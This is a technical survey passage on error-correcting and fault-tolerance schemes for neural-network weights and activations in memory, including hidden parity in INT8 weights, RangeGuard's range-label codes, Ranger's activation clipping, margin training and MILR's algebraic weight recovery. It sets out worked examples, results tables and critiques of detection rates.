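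The scheme fails if any of the first seven weights in a block falls outside the range from −64 to 63. Such weights are rare, but six of the networks each started with between about 3,500 and 80,000 of them in those positions. Recording their locations would take storage, so Guan and colleagues retrain the network instead. After each training step, software clips the first seven weights of every block to the allowed range, and later steps adjust the other weights to compensate.

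Clipping the few large weights reduced the accuracy of SqueezeNet, a small classifier, from 57.0% to 11.5% after the first training step. Accuracy recovered to 57.1% after 46,000 steps, or about four passes through the training images. VGG16, a much larger network, took 20 passes and finished 0.01 points below its original accuracy.

The researchers then flipped random weight bits, repeating each test ten times. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, at a BER of 0.1%.

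| Protection | Extra storage | VGG16 | ResNet-18 | SqueezeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.9 | 73.0 | 64.8 |
| One parity bit per weight, bad weights set to zero | 12.5% | 1.0 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| Ordinary SECDED | 12.5% | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| SECDED inside the weights | 0 | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The hidden code did as well as ordinary SECDED, within the variation between runs. The second row is just as interesting. Zeroing bad weights prevented 94% of ResNet-18's loss, compared with 96% for SECDED, so most of the benefit came from getting rid of wrong values and little from restoring the right ones. (Guan and colleagues also tried replacing a bad weight with the average of its neighbors, which worked less well than zero.)

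The paper states that its code gives the same protection as SECDED with eight check bits. That is true for one or two errors in a block, but not for dense errors. The hidden code has only 128 syndromes, and its decoder treats 65 of them as error-free or correctable, so it fails to detect a large random error 51% of the time, compared with 28.5% for ordinary SECDED. It also miscorrects every triple error, because every syndrome a triple error can produce matches that of a single-bit error. The tests could hardly reveal these failures, since independent flips at a bit error rate of 0.1% put three or more errors into only about 0.004% of blocks.

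Copying the sign bit makes up for some of this. If a sign flip escapes correction, the decoder also copies the wrong sign into bit 6, and the two changes partly cancel, so the weight moves by 64 steps instead of 128.

The number of small weights also depends on how software chooses the scale factor. Guan and colleagues used one scale for a whole tensor, so a single extreme weight could make nearly all the others look small. A separate scale for each channel or small group of weights preserves more precision but stretches each group to fill the range. If weights follow a bell curve and every 4,096 of them share a scale, about 6% fall outside the −64 to 63 range, and roughly a third of blocks would have a large weight among the first seven. If every 128 share a scale, those figures rise to about 16% and 70%. Retraining would then have to clip far more weights than it did in 2019.

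### Two errors per block, worked through

Lee and Yang (2022), in *Value-aware Parity Insertion ECC for Fault-tolerant Deep Neural Network*, aimed to avoid retraining. They report that, on average, networks using their method kept their accuracy at bit error rates 15.1 times as high as with Guan and colleagues' scheme and 122.5 times as high as with Weight Nulling.

Smaller weights have more spare bits. A weight between −32 and 31 has the same value in bits 7, 6 and 5, so two of those bits can hold check bits. In the networks that Guan and colleagues measured, between 95% and 99.8% of weights had a magnitude below 32. These spare bits leave enough room for a code that corrects two errors. The example below uses a simplified layout to show how such a code fits into one block.

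A BCH code that corrects any two errors in 64 bits needs 14 check bits, which leaves 50 bits for data. Seven weights can each give up bits 6 and 5 and keep six bits, while the eighth keeps all eight, and 7 × 6 + 8 = 50. Take the weights 5, −3, 12, 0, −20, 7, 31 and −9, and suppose the encoder computes the check bits 10 01 11 00 10 01 11. It writes each pair just after a sign bit:

| Weight | Original bits | Check bits | Stored bits |
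|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 00000101 | 10 | 01000101 |
| −3 | 11111101 | 01 | 10111101 |
| 12 | 00001100 | 11 | 01101100 |
| 0 | 00000000 | 00 | 00000000 |
| −20 | 11101100 | 10 | 11001100 |
| 7 | 00000111 | 01 | 00100111 |
| 31 | 00011111 | 11 | 01111111 |
| −9 | 11110111 | none | 11110111 |

Suppose the sign bit of the first weight and bit 4 of the sixth both flip. The memory then returns 11000101 and 00110111 for those weights. The decoder computes the syndrome over all 64 bits, uses it to locate both errors, and flips the two bits back. It then copies the sign bit of each of the first seven weights into bits 6 and 5. The first weight becomes 00000101, or 5, and the sixth becomes 00000111, or 7. All eight weights have their original values again, whereas SECDED could only have reported an error.

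The code could not correct a third flip. The decoder accepts 2,081 of the 16,384 possible syndromes (one for a clean block, 64 for single errors and 2,016 for double errors), so it would miss 12.7% of large random errors. Even when an error gets through, copying the sign bit keeps the first seven weights between −32 and 31. An uncorrected sign flip would turn 5 into −27, compared with −123 in ordinary INT8.

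Large weights are the difficulty here too. The weight 69 is 01000101, and its top three bits are not all the same, so it has no spare high bits. If 95% of weights are small, only 70% of blocks have seven small weights in the required places. A scheme that does not retrain the network could instead store check bits in the two lowest bits of a large weight, which changes the weight by at most three steps. But the decoder must then know which layout each weight uses, and that information needs protection, like the flags in *Stealth ECC*.

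The benefit of correcting a second error depends on the BER. The table shows the chance that independent flips leave a block with more errors than its code can correct.

| BER | Ordinary SECDED, 72 bits | Hidden SECDED, 64 bits | Hidden two-error code, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0025% | 0.0020% | 0.000004% |
| 0.1% | 0.24% | 0.19% | 0.004% |
| 1% | 16% | 13% | 2.7% |
| 6% | 93% | 90% | 75% |

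Lee and Yang's 15-fold improvement depends on the network tolerating almost no failed blocks. If it tolerates one in 2.5 million, or about one in all of ResNet-50, a one-error code reaches that limit at a BER of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ and a two-error code at 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times higher. If it tolerates one in a thousand, the two-error code's BER limit is only about four times higher. The gain therefore shrinks as errors become more frequent.

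### Later schemes and floating-point weights

Burel, Evans and Anghel (2021) introduced opportunistic parity, which stores parity bits inside the weights, in *Zero-Overhead Protection for CNN Weights*. E3-CODE, which Kamineni and colleagues presented at a design automation conference in 2026, stores the check bits of an error-correcting code in the weights.

*SANAI*, whose team shares two members with E3-CODE's, describes both schemes as applying one policy to every layer and bit plane and keeping the parity next to the data it protects. *SANAI* instead moves the parity to other layers and ties it to a secret key. It also reports E3-CODE's results for bursts of errors. At a BER of 6%, ResNet-50 scored 70.0% on ImageNet with the basic version and 74.7%, close to its normal accuracy, with a stronger version called E3-CODE-H. The compact network MobileNet-V2 scored 69.9% with the basic version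 at a BER of 1.5%, but at 6% it scored 36.9% with the basic version and 65.5% with the stronger one.

Floating-point weights have spare bits at both ends. *On improving the robustness of CNNs using In-Parameter Zero-Space ECCs*, a 2024 talk by Ruiz García, presents work that identifies bits with no significant effect on a network and stores check bits there. The case study was a version of LeNet-5 with 45,539 parameters. FP32 has plenty of room for check bits because its mantissa has 23 bits. BF16 has only seven mantissa bits, but a SECDED code stored inside a group of four BF16 weights needs only seven check bits, so two low mantissa bits from each weight are enough. With rounding, this changes a weight by at most about 1.6%.

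The exponent has more room for check bits, and it can hold them without reducing precision. Almost all important BF16 weights have magnitudes between about 0.00003 and 2, where the top four exponent bits are always 0111, so a decoder could fill in those bits even if they weren't stored.

### When the spare bits run out

Hidden parity works best in formats that store more bits than the network needs, but model owners have been removing those bits to save memory. An INT4 weight has 16 possible values, and using its lowest bit for parity leaves eight, a large loss for a network already reduced to four bits per weight. Guan and colleagues warned in 2019 that formats below eight bits might have too few bits to spare, and *SANAI*'s spare capacity also runs out at INT4.

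Using carrier bits for checks also rules out other uses of that memory. A 16-bit weight with three mantissa bits used for checks is effectively a 13-bit weight plus three check bits, an overhead of 23%. If the network doesn't need those three bits, its owner could in principle store 13-bit weights and use the saved memory for a separate code or anything else. Hidden parity makes sense mostly because hardware supports only a few widths, such as 16 and 8 bits, so the spare bits would otherwise go to waste.

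Retraining is a serious obstacle for large models. Four to 20 passes over the training data may be acceptable for an image classifier, but saving 12.5% of a large language model's memory would not justify the computation needed to repeat its training even once. Many users also run downloaded models and do not have the training data. Retraining can also shape only the weights. Activations and key-value caches are produced while the model runs, so a scheme for them must encode arbitrary values as the hardware writes them. Guan and colleagues left out activations because these exist for only milliseconds, but a key-value cache can last through a long conversation.

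If the check bits are in the low bits, ordinary software can read the weights without a decoder, with only a slight loss of precision. Weights with check bits in the high positions are unusable until a decoder removes them. In the worked example, a program that skipped the decoder would read 5 as 69 and 12 as 108. Decoding in software when the model loads requires no new hardware, but it doesn't protect against bits that flip afterward.

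### Bursts

A burst that strikes a block damages the weights and their check bits together. Moving the check bits elsewhere helps only a little, because the burst can still put too many errors into the weights alone. Successful repair depends on how many bits of one codeword a single fault can reach. If a 32-bit burst falls inside one of the 64-bit blocks above and each bit has an even chance of flipping, the two-error code has one chance in eight million of repairing the block. *Stealth ECC* survives a dead chip only because its layout puts no more than three bits of a codeword on any chip.

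That kind of interleaving is hard to reproduce on a GPU that reads 32 bytes at a time, but BF16 weights have enough spare bits for a different solution. Each 32-byte read holds 16 weights. Using the top four exponent bits of each weight to store check bits would provide 64 of them, the minimum for correcting a 32-bit burst. A Reed-Solomon code with 24 data symbols and eight check symbols, each eight bits long, fits the block and corrects any four wrong symbols. It would correct a 32-bit burst from a failed sub-wordline driver if the burst fills four whole symbols, and it would fail to detect only about 0.0008% of larger random errors. The GPU's usual 16 check bits would remain available for other uses.

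This is a calculation from the number format, and building it would be difficult for several reasons. The few weights larger than 2 would need flags to mark them as exceptions. Weights smaller than 0.00003 would have to be rounded up to that size, though this should be harmless. The scheme would not suit activations, which often exceed 2, so the memory controller would have to identify which blocks hold weights. Correcting four symbols also takes a larger and slower circuit than SECDED, and every read would have to pass through it.

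## Accepting a bounded error instead of restoring exact bits

Sixteen check bits per block cannot restore a 32-bit burst exactly, but a neural network rarely needs the exact value back. The decoder can instead accept a bounded error, which means returning an approximate value whose distance from the original has a known limit. Suppose a burst destroys an activation of 2.5. An exact code would return 2.5, while masking returns 0 because the decoder has detected the error but has no information about the value's size. If the check bits also show that the value was between 2 and 4, the decoder can return 2, which is off by less than 2.

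Masking does little harm to a weight of 0.01, but it can erase a large activation that the rest of the network depends on. A bounded repair preserves the value's approximate size, which takes far fewer check bits than restoring the exact value.

### Check bits for ranges

The most developed scheme of this kind is RangeGuard, which Ko and colleagues presented at the International Symposium on Computer Architecture in 2026. It works within the usual GPU budget of 16 check bits per 256 data bits:

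1. When the memory controller writes a block, it gives each value a short label for the numerical range that contains it.
2. A Reed-Solomon encoder computes 16 check bits from the labels.
3. The controller discards the labels and stores the original values, at full precision, with the check bits.
4. When it reads the block, it works out the labels again from the values it receives. A damaged value may produce a wrong label.
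5. The decoder uses the check bits to correct the wrong labels.
6. Wherever the decoder changed a label, the controller replaces the value with a fixed representative of the correct range. All other values pass through as they arrived.

The controller can discard the labels because an intact value always produces its label again.

Ko and colleagues choose the ranges to minimize the average error after a repair. For values on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the best four ranges meet at −0.82σ, 0 and 0.82σ, and the best representatives are ±0.38σ and ±1.27σ. To keep the circuit small, the practical version reads only the exponent field, so each range covers one or more whole powers of two, and positive and negative values share a label.

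With σ = 4 and 16 ranges, this criterion gives label 0 to magnitudes below about 0.001, labels 1 to 14 to the 14 ranges between there and 16, each spanning a doubling, and label 15 to larger magnitudes. The example below uses these labels for a 256-bit block of eight FP32 values. A fault has destroyed the second and eighth values (64 bits), and a separate flip has changed the highest mantissa bit of the first value.

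| Value written | Its label | Value read | Label from the read | Label after decoding | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 2.5 | 12 | 3 × 10²⁰ | 15 | 12 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 | 5 | 5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 13 | 5 | 13 | 13 | 5 |
| −0.2 | 8 | −0.2 | 8 | 8 | −0.2 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 11 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.004 | 3 | 0.004 | 3 | 3 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.00002 | 0 | 14 | 8 |

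Each label has four bits, so the code protects eight 4-bit symbols with four 4-bit check symbols and can correct errors in any two symbols. It restores labels 12 and 14, and the controller delivers 2 and 8 in place of 2.5 and 9. The error in the first value doesn't change its label, so it uses none of the code's correction capacity and remains uncorrected.

Repairing any two 32-bit groups exactly would take at least 128 check bits, half the size of the block. The labels need 16 check bits because they are an eighth as long as the values.

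### Shorter labels for 16-bit values

A 256-bit block holds sixteen BF16 values, twice as many as in the example, but the number of check bits stays the same. Ko and colleagues keep one symbol for each 32-bit group, so that a failed sub-wordline driver still damages only one symbol. The two BF16 values in a group have to share the group's label bits.

| Version | Groups it can correct per block | Label for FP32 | Label for BF16 | Label for 8-bit values |
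|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit symbols | 1 | 8 bits, 256 ranges | 4 bits, 16 ranges | 2 bits, 4 ranges |
| 4-bit symbols | 2 | 4 bits, 16 ranges | 2 bits, 4 ranges | 1 bit, 2 ranges |

The scheme can either approximate the original value more closely or survive a second fault. In the version with 4-bit symbols, the label for an 8-bit value can only separate two ranges, so the repair is very coarse.

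Different data also need different maps, and some data, such as instructions and memory addresses, need exact repair because an approximate value would be useless. RangeGuard uses spare high bits of the memory address to indicate to the controller which map applies to a region, or that the region uses ordinary SECDED instead. The operating system has to set these bits correctly for every region.

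### Which faults it repairs

Ko and colleagues simulated a billion faults of each type. In every type except the one-bit fault, each bit in the affected area had a 50% chance of flipping. The baseline is their simulated HBM3-style memory with exact on-die correction.

| Fault in one block | Exact baseline repairs | RangeGuard, 8-bit symbols | RangeGuard, 4-bit symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit, two adjacent bits, or up to 16 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
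| Up to 32 bits | 0.003% | 100% | 100% |
| One bit plus another bit | 4.9% | 94.5% | 100% |
| One bit plus two adjacent bits | 4.6% | 94.4% | 100% |
| One bit plus up to 16 bits | 0% | 88.4% | 100% |
| One bit plus up to 32 bits | 0% | 75.1% | 100% |
| Whole block | 0% | 0% | 0.0001% |

In the RangeGuard columns, an error counts as repaired if the value stays in its range, even though the value is still wrong. That is why a code that corrects one symbol can handle 94.5% of double faults. The 94.5% rate implies that only about one flip in four changed a label.

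Neither version can repair a fault that corrupts the whole block. Ko and colleagues report that both detect such faults 99.998% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with their codes. Sixteen check bits miss that few errors only when the decoder makes no corrections. With 8-bit symbols, the decoder accepts 2,551 of the 65,536 possible syndromes, 10 × 255 for correcting one of the ten symbols and one for a clean block. With 4-bit symbols, it accepts 15,031. If the fault scrambles the check bits too, every syndrome is equally likely, and the decoders should pass 3.9% and 22.9% of these faults as good data. Unless the hardware makes some further check, RangeGuard's wider repairs make its detection considerably weaker, and SECDED, which misses about 0.4%, is safer against whole-block faults.

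RangeGuard also does not detect a single flipped mantissa bit, which SECDED would correct and let the hardware log. The on-die code in HBM3 would normally correct such a flip first, but not if it occurred on the wires outside the memory cells. A worn connection that keeps flipping low bits could therefore go unreported for a long time, and operators rely on error reports to decide which parts of a memory to retire.

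### Accuracy and cost

The researchers tested accuracy by applying their DDR5-based mix of faults to the same three BF16 models as before. ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B kept near-normal accuracy up to a BER of 10⁻⁷. Llama-3.2-1B kept it up to 10⁻⁶ and lost only a little at 10⁻⁵. Without protection, the two Llama models had failed at a BER of around 10⁻¹⁰.

In a rough calculation, one run of Llama-3.2-1B exposes about ten billion blocks, nearly all of them activations. At a BER of 10⁻⁶, about 230,000 of those blocks contain a fault, but only about three contain two. At 10⁻⁵, the number with two faults rises to about 280, because it grows with the square of the BER. The version with 8-bit symbols did better on ResNet-50 and Llama-3.2-1B, probably because its approximations are closer, while the version that can correct two groups did better on the larger Llama.

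Data-center DRAM with an error-correcting code typically has a bit error rate of 10⁻¹¹ or less, ten thousand times below the lowest of these limits. The main benefit there would therefore be fewer interruptions, because a burst that now stops a job would instead cause a small error in one or two values. The tests covered only inference, so they don't show whether a long training run could tolerate such errors.

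The results depend on choosing a suitable map. With four ranges, accuracy fell sharply when σ was much too small or much too large for the model's values. A separate map for each tensor approximated the values more closely but needed much more circuitry, and a single 16-range map with σ = 4 was good enough at a BER of 10⁻⁵.

The hardware is small and adds little delay. An encoder and decoder for BF16 take about 21,900 logic gates with 16 ranges and 9,800 with four. The larger circuit is mostly comparators, because it checks the exponents of all 16 values against all 16 table entries at once. Even several hundred copies, to serve many memory channels, would use well under 0.1% of the transistors in a current GPU. Each read takes one extra clock cycle. In simulations of an NVIDIA V100, a GPU from 2017, this slowed eleven general computing benchmarks by 0.008% on average and by less than 0.05%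 in the worst case. None of the benchmarks was a language model, but one cycle is short compared with the time any GPU memory read takes.

### Errors that leave the label unchanged

Ko and colleagues give an example of a four-range map for BF16, again with σ = 4:

| Magnitude | Exponent field | Replacement after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 to 127 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 128 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 129 | 4 |
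| 8 and above | 130 to 255 | 8 |

Some errors get past this map, and one of its repairs is worse than masking:

| Original | Bits that flip | Corrupted value | Does the label change? | Value delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0117 | Top exponent bit | 4 × 10³⁶ | Yes | 0.5 |
| 0.0117 | Three lowest exponent bits | 1.5 | No | 1.5 |
| 0.0117 | Sign | −0.0117 | No | −0.0117 |
| 3 | Sign | −3 | No | −3 |
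| 10 | Second-highest exponent bit | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | No | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

In the second row, a weight grows 128-fold, from 0.0117 to 1.5, and passes as correct because both values are below 2. Nearly all weights are in this lowest range. Their labels change only when the top exponent bit changes, so the map, like MSET's three copies of that bit, guarantees that the weight stays below 2.

In the first row, the controller delivers 0.5, about 43 times the original weight of 0.0117, even though only one bit was wrong and flipping it back would have restored the weight exactly. Setting the weight to zero would have caused an error of just 0.0117. Even zeroing the whole block would be better. If its sixteen weights are each about 0.02 in size, zeroing them all causes a total squared error of 0.0064, compared with 0.23 for replacing a single weight with 0.5. RangeGuard can use a separate map for weights,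 with a smaller σ and a smaller replacement value, and it should do so to avoid errors this large.

The last row is the most serious. The top range has no upper limit, so an activation of 10 can grow to 10²⁰ without changing its label. On a bell curve with σ = 4, about 4.6% of values are 8 or larger in magnitude. The good accuracy in the tests suggests that such errors were rare there, but some models have much larger activations. *Rotated Robustness* reports a channel that reaches 141 in the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The error is bounded only if the top range has an upper limit or the hardware rejects values above a ceiling.

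A map that reads only the exponent cannot detect sign flips. Ko and colleagues list these flips among the harmful changes of range when they describe the design, and their bell-curve map would detect many of them, but the simpler map they built cannot. The simpler map also provides no reliable sign for the replacement value. If a burst corrupts a 9 and flips its sign bit, a controller that uses that bit will return −8, an error of 17.

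The paper's measurements partly address this objection. Sign flips in Llama-3.2-1B did no significant harm below a BER of 10⁻⁵, the rate at which RangeGuard itself starts to lose accuracy. When errors are scattered, leaving signs unprotected therefore reduces accuracy very little.

That answer doesn't cover the change from 0.0117 to 1.5, which is an exponent error. Flips in the lower exponent bits did severe damage at a BER of only 10⁻⁸, but most of that damage probably came from larger values. In a number between 2 and 8, flipping one of the middle exponent bits can multiply the value by billions, which the map detects. If the number is below 2, such a flip cannot push it past 2.

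An error of 1.49 in one weight still matters if the weight multiplies a very large activation. On the channel where the activation reaches 141, it would change an output by 210. *Rotated Robustness* reports that one flipped bit in an INT8 weight on that channel raised the model's perplexity from 6 to about 428,000. INT8 limits the size of every weight error, but that limit alone did not protect the model.

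A map with 16 ranges would detect the change from 0.0117 to 1.5, because the two values have different labels. But with finer ranges, smaller errors also change the label. A flip in the lowest exponent bit, which only doubles or halves a value, then uses up the one correction that this version can make in a block.

### Setting damaged weights to zero

Masking takes less information than a range repair because the decoder only has to identify the wrong value. SPW, a method by Raji and colleagues, gives each weight its own SECDED code. It corrects one wrong bit and masks the weight if it detects two.

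They tested it on a version of LeNet with 80,680 weights. The table gives the median accuracy with errors in all layers. In the last column, the researchers allowed no more than two flips in any weight.

| BER | No protection | SECDED alone | SPW | SPW, at most two flips per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 23% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 66% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% | 14% | 98.7% |
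| 10% | 10% | 10% | about 10% | 31% |

The reported gain of more than 300% at a BER of 10% comes from the last column, where SPW scored 30.9% and SECDED alone scored 10.0%. That is three times the accuracy, on a test that rules out the errors SPW handles worst. Without the cap, SPW did no better than guessing. (The paper prints 0.992 for this case, apparently a misprint for 0.0992, since errors in only some of the layers already reduced accuracy to about 0.10.)

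The results at lower error rates support masking more strongly. At a BER of 0.1%, only about 18 of the 80,680 weights should have two wrong bits, assuming check bits flip as often as data bits. Leaving those weights as they were reduced the network's accuracy by about a third, while setting them to zero caused no measurable loss.

At a BER of 1%, about 1,500 weights have two wrong bits, and the last column shows that the network can work without them. About 100 others have three or more wrong bits. SECDED often miscorrects these, so many of them stay in use with wrong values, which accounts for the whole drop from 98.7% to 14%. Masking therefore depends on how well the code detects errors, and for dense errors a code that detects more and corrects less would suit it better.

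Hardware that can identify the faulty bit can keep more of the weight. Raji and colleagues describe Minerva, a low-power accelerator from 2016 that checks for failed memory reads by sampling each one twice and replaces a faulty bit with a copy of the sign bit. In a two's-complement integer of small magnitude, the high bits all equal the sign bit, so the copy is usually correct in the positions where an error would change the value most. The rule doesn't help if the sign bit itself is wrong.

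### Clipping activations

Software can also limit the damage after a wrong value has entered the computation. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which runs a sample of the training data through the network, records the highest and lowest output of each activation function, and adds a step that forces later outputs into that range.

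The caps have to cover more than the activation functions. In one of the paper's examples, one activation layer has a maximum of 10 and the next has a maximum of 1,000. Between them is a pooling step, which passes on the largest of several values, and a fault there changes a 2 into 1,026. If only the activation layers have caps, the faulty value still reaches 1,000 and the error spreads to every output of the next layer. A pooling step cannot produce a value larger than its inputs, so Ranger applies the first cap there too and reduces the faulty value to 10.

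The researchers flipped single bits in the results of operations in six image classifiers. Ranger reduced the share of flips that changed the classification from 14.92% to 0.44%. Its caps required 0.53% more arithmetic on average across all eight networks tested and didn't lower any network's accuracy when there were no faults.

The other two networks steer cars. In one run, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger corrected it to 156.91°. With Ranger, the share of faults that caused a large deviation fell from 25% to 0.5% for one network, but only from 20% to 7% for the other. The second network computes its angle with an arctangent, which can turn a small input error into a large change of direction.

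Chen and colleagues assume that codes already protect the memory and that only one fault strikes the processor during a run. Ranger therefore supplements memory protection. It would also catch some effects of a bad weight, but the weight would remain wrong and produce a new error for every input. Ranger lets through any error that stays below its cap, just as RangeGuard lets through errors that stay within its range.

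*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) protects only the critical layers of text-generating language models, and its slides list heavy overhead and the choice of layers as the open questions about range restriction. In their example, a fault turns a 1 into a 9, which is above the recorded maximum, and the correction sets it to 0. Capping it at the maximum would have left it at 6 or more, because the same layer also contains a 6. Zero is the better guess when most values are small. Huang and colleagues found that generating the first output token is highly sensitive to errors in computation but less so to errors in memory, so checks on computed values may be most useful at that stage.

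### Training networks to tolerate errors

A direct way to prepare a network for wrong bits is to flip random bits in its weights during training. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) combined this with a strict limit on the size of the weights, which makes the network spread its information more evenly so that no single weight is essential. Earlier work had trained on the fixed error pattern of a particular chip, whereas this method used fresh random errors at every step so that the trained network would also tolerate errors on other chips and at other voltages. A follow-up, *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021), extended the training to errors chosen to do the most harm.

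*MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026) argues that flipping bits during training scales badly. The software has to make a random decision for every bit, training at high error rates can lower the network's accuracy when memory is error-free, and the overhead grows with the model. The paper instead trains for a large margin, the gap between a classifier's highest score and the next. If the correct class scores 10 and the runner-up scores 7, memory errors have to reduce the gap by 3 before the answer changes.

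Standard training mainly requires the correct score to be the highest. MCEL subtracts a margin m from the correct score before it computes the loss:

loss = −log[ exp(yᵢ − m) / (exp(yᵢ − m) + Σ exp(yⱼ)) ]

Here yᵢ is the score of the correct class, and the sum covers all the others. The loss is low only if yᵢ exceeds the other scores by well over m. A margin means little if the network can enlarge all its scores, so MCEL first squeezes each raw score z into a fixed range, using y = L × tanh(z/L) with L = 100. The scores then lie between −100 and 100, and a margin of 32 is 16% of that range.

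At a bit error rate of 1%, a network with 4-bit weights scored 15.32% higher on small pictures of clothing when trained with MCEL than with standard training. Its average margin was about 20 times as large. Gains were smaller with 8-bit weights. On a harder set of photographs, margins grew only about threefold and the network tolerated fewer errors.

All of these networks were small classifiers. Yayla and Kumar write that the method doesn't extend directly to generative models, where a single margin between classes isn't enough to define a good answer. A language model chooses each token by comparing scores, but several tokens may be equally good, and forcing a wide gap between them would make the model overconfident. Work on larger architectures has begun. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), for example, comes with code for "fault hardened transformers". Any method that changes training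 has to justify its cost for a large model, and it can't help people who run a model someone else has already trained.

### Spreading an error by rotation

*Rotated Robustness* needs no training. It addresses the case in which a moderate weight error meets a very large activation. A layer computes Y = XW, where X holds the activations and W the weights. For any rotation matrix Q, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it,

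XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Software can therefore rotate the weights once, before the model runs, and rotate the activations at run time, without changing the result except for rounding. The rotation mixes channels. With two channels, it turns the activations (a, 0) into (a/√2, a/√2). With d channels, it can spread an outlier a so that each channel receives only a/√d. The outlier of about 6 in OPT-125M, spread over 768 channels, adds only about 0.22 to each, close to the size of the neighboring values before the rotation.

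Rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared activations, so a randomly placed weight error of a given size causes the same squared output error on average. Rotation does improve the worst case, because it leaves no channel where a single error can ruin the model.

The researchers tested four language models with INT8 weights at a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or more than 15 million flips in the larger models. They ran 1,000 trials per model and counted a perplexity above 100 as a failure. Without rotation, Qwen2.5-7B failed in 3.4% of trials and the other three models in 0.1 or 0.2%. With rotation, no trial failed, and the highest perplexity was 15.5. The result is convincing for Qwen2.5-7B. For the other models, a drop from one or two failures in 1,000 to none could be chance, but their worst perplexities, which ranged from 150 to 930 without rotation, also fell below 16.

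In this method, how thoroughly each channel is mixed depends on how large its activations get. A general-purpose rotation from QuaRot, a method for making quantization more accurate, did just as well against random errors, so the benefit in this test came from rotation itself, and the selective design mostly saved time. On an NVIDIA H200, the selective design slowed prompt processing by 5 to 14%, compared with 14 to 68% for the general version. It also slowed the generation of each token by up to 10% and added at most 0.6% to storage.

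The tests covered only errors in the INT8 weights of linear layers, not in scale factors, embeddings or normalization weights. Rotation also relies on the number format to limit each error. If an exponent flip turns a BF16 weight into 10³⁷, spreading an activation of 1 over 4,096 channels reduces the resulting error at most 64-fold, which leaves it above 10³⁵.

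## Recovering weights from the network's arithmetic or from a clean copy

Masking a lost weight or replacing it with an approximate value limits the damage but does not restore the weight. Exact recovery needs information from outside the damaged block, which can come from two sources. The first is the network's own arithmetic. A layer's inputs, outputs and weights satisfy equations, so software can solve for the weights from the inputs and outputs. The second is a clean copy of the model on disk. Both sources work however many bits of a weight are wrong.

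### A layer with four weights

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

y₁ = ax₁ + bx₂

y₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

Suppose the weights are a = 2, b = −1, c = 3 and d = 4. While the memory is still intact, software runs two inputs through the layer and stores the results somewhere safe. The input (1, 2) gives the output (0, 11), and the input (3, 1) gives (5, 13). A fault then destroys all four weights. The stored pairs provide two equations for each output:

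a + 2b = 0 and 3a + b = 5

c + 2d = 11 and 3c + d = 13

The first line has only one solution, a = 2 and b = −1, and the second gives c = 3 and d = 4. The calculation doesn't use the damaged memory.

One pair is not enough to determine both weights, because a + 2b = 0 holds for a = 2 and b = −1 but also for a = 0 and b = 0. A second input of (2, 4) would not help, because it is the first one doubled and yields the same equation. But if b is known to be intact, one pair is enough, since a + 2 × (−1) = 0 gives a = 2. Locating the damaged weights therefore reduces the data needed to recover them.

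Rounding can make the recovered weights inaccurate even when there are enough equations. If the two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.001b. A rounding error of 0.0001 in a stored output then becomes an error of 0.1 in b.

### How MILR repairs a convolutional network

Ponader and colleagues built MILR on this principle in 2020. They wanted to repair the dense errors that appear when memory encryption scrambles a whole block. MILR is a software library for convolutional networks, and it keeps its recovery data on a disk or in another memory that rarely fails:

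- Seeds for a pseudo-random number generator, which can recreate the test inputs at any time.
- Partial checkpoints, which hold a few outputs of each layer and serve only to detect errors.
- Full checkpoints, which hold the complete input or output of some layers and serve to solve for weights.

To check the network, MILR recreates the test inputs, runs each layer and compares the results with the partial checkpoints. If a layer fails, MILR runs the nearest earlier checkpoint forward to get the layer's correct input, and runs the nearest later checkpoint backward, inverting each layer on the way, to get its correct output. It then uses this input and output to solve for the layer's weights. Because both runs pass through other layers, MILR can guarantee a repair only if a single layer between two checkpoints is damaged. Pooling layers cannot run backward because they discard information,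 so each one needs its own checkpoint.

In a dense layer with N inputs, each output depends on N weights. Each stored run of the layer gives one equation for those weights, so recovering them all takes at least N runs. When MILR has too few runs, it generates extra inputs from a seed, but it has to store their outputs.

A convolutional layer produces more equations from a single input because it applies the same filter at many positions. A filter that covers F × F pixels in Z channels has F²Z weights. Applying it at G × G positions gives G² equations, so full recovery requires G² ≥ F²Z. The first layer of the paper's digit-recognition network meets this condition, with nine weights per filter and 676 positions, but the third convolutional layer does not, with 288 weights per filter and only 100 positions.

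For such layers, MILR offers only partial recovery. It stores short checksums over groups of four weights along the rows and columns of the weight array, and marks a weight as suspect if the checksums for both its row group and its column group fail. MILR then treats only the suspect weights as unknown and can solve for up to G² of them in each filter.

MILR can fail to recover a layer's weights even when it has more equations than unknowns. Each filter in the second convolutional layer has 288 weights and is applied at 576 positions, giving 576 equations, yet Ponader and colleagues list this layer among those that MILR could not restore completely. One likely reason is that many of the equations are redundant. MILR ignores activation functions during recovery, so if it starts from the original image, the second layer's inputs are linear combinations of pixels. Each 3 × 3 window in that layer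 then depends on only 25 pixels, which allows at most 26 independent equations, counting one for the constant terms.

### What MILR achieved and what it stored

The tests used three small image classifiers with FP32 weights. The comparison baseline gave each weight its own SECDED code with seven check bits. Accuracy figures here are shares of the accuracy without errors.

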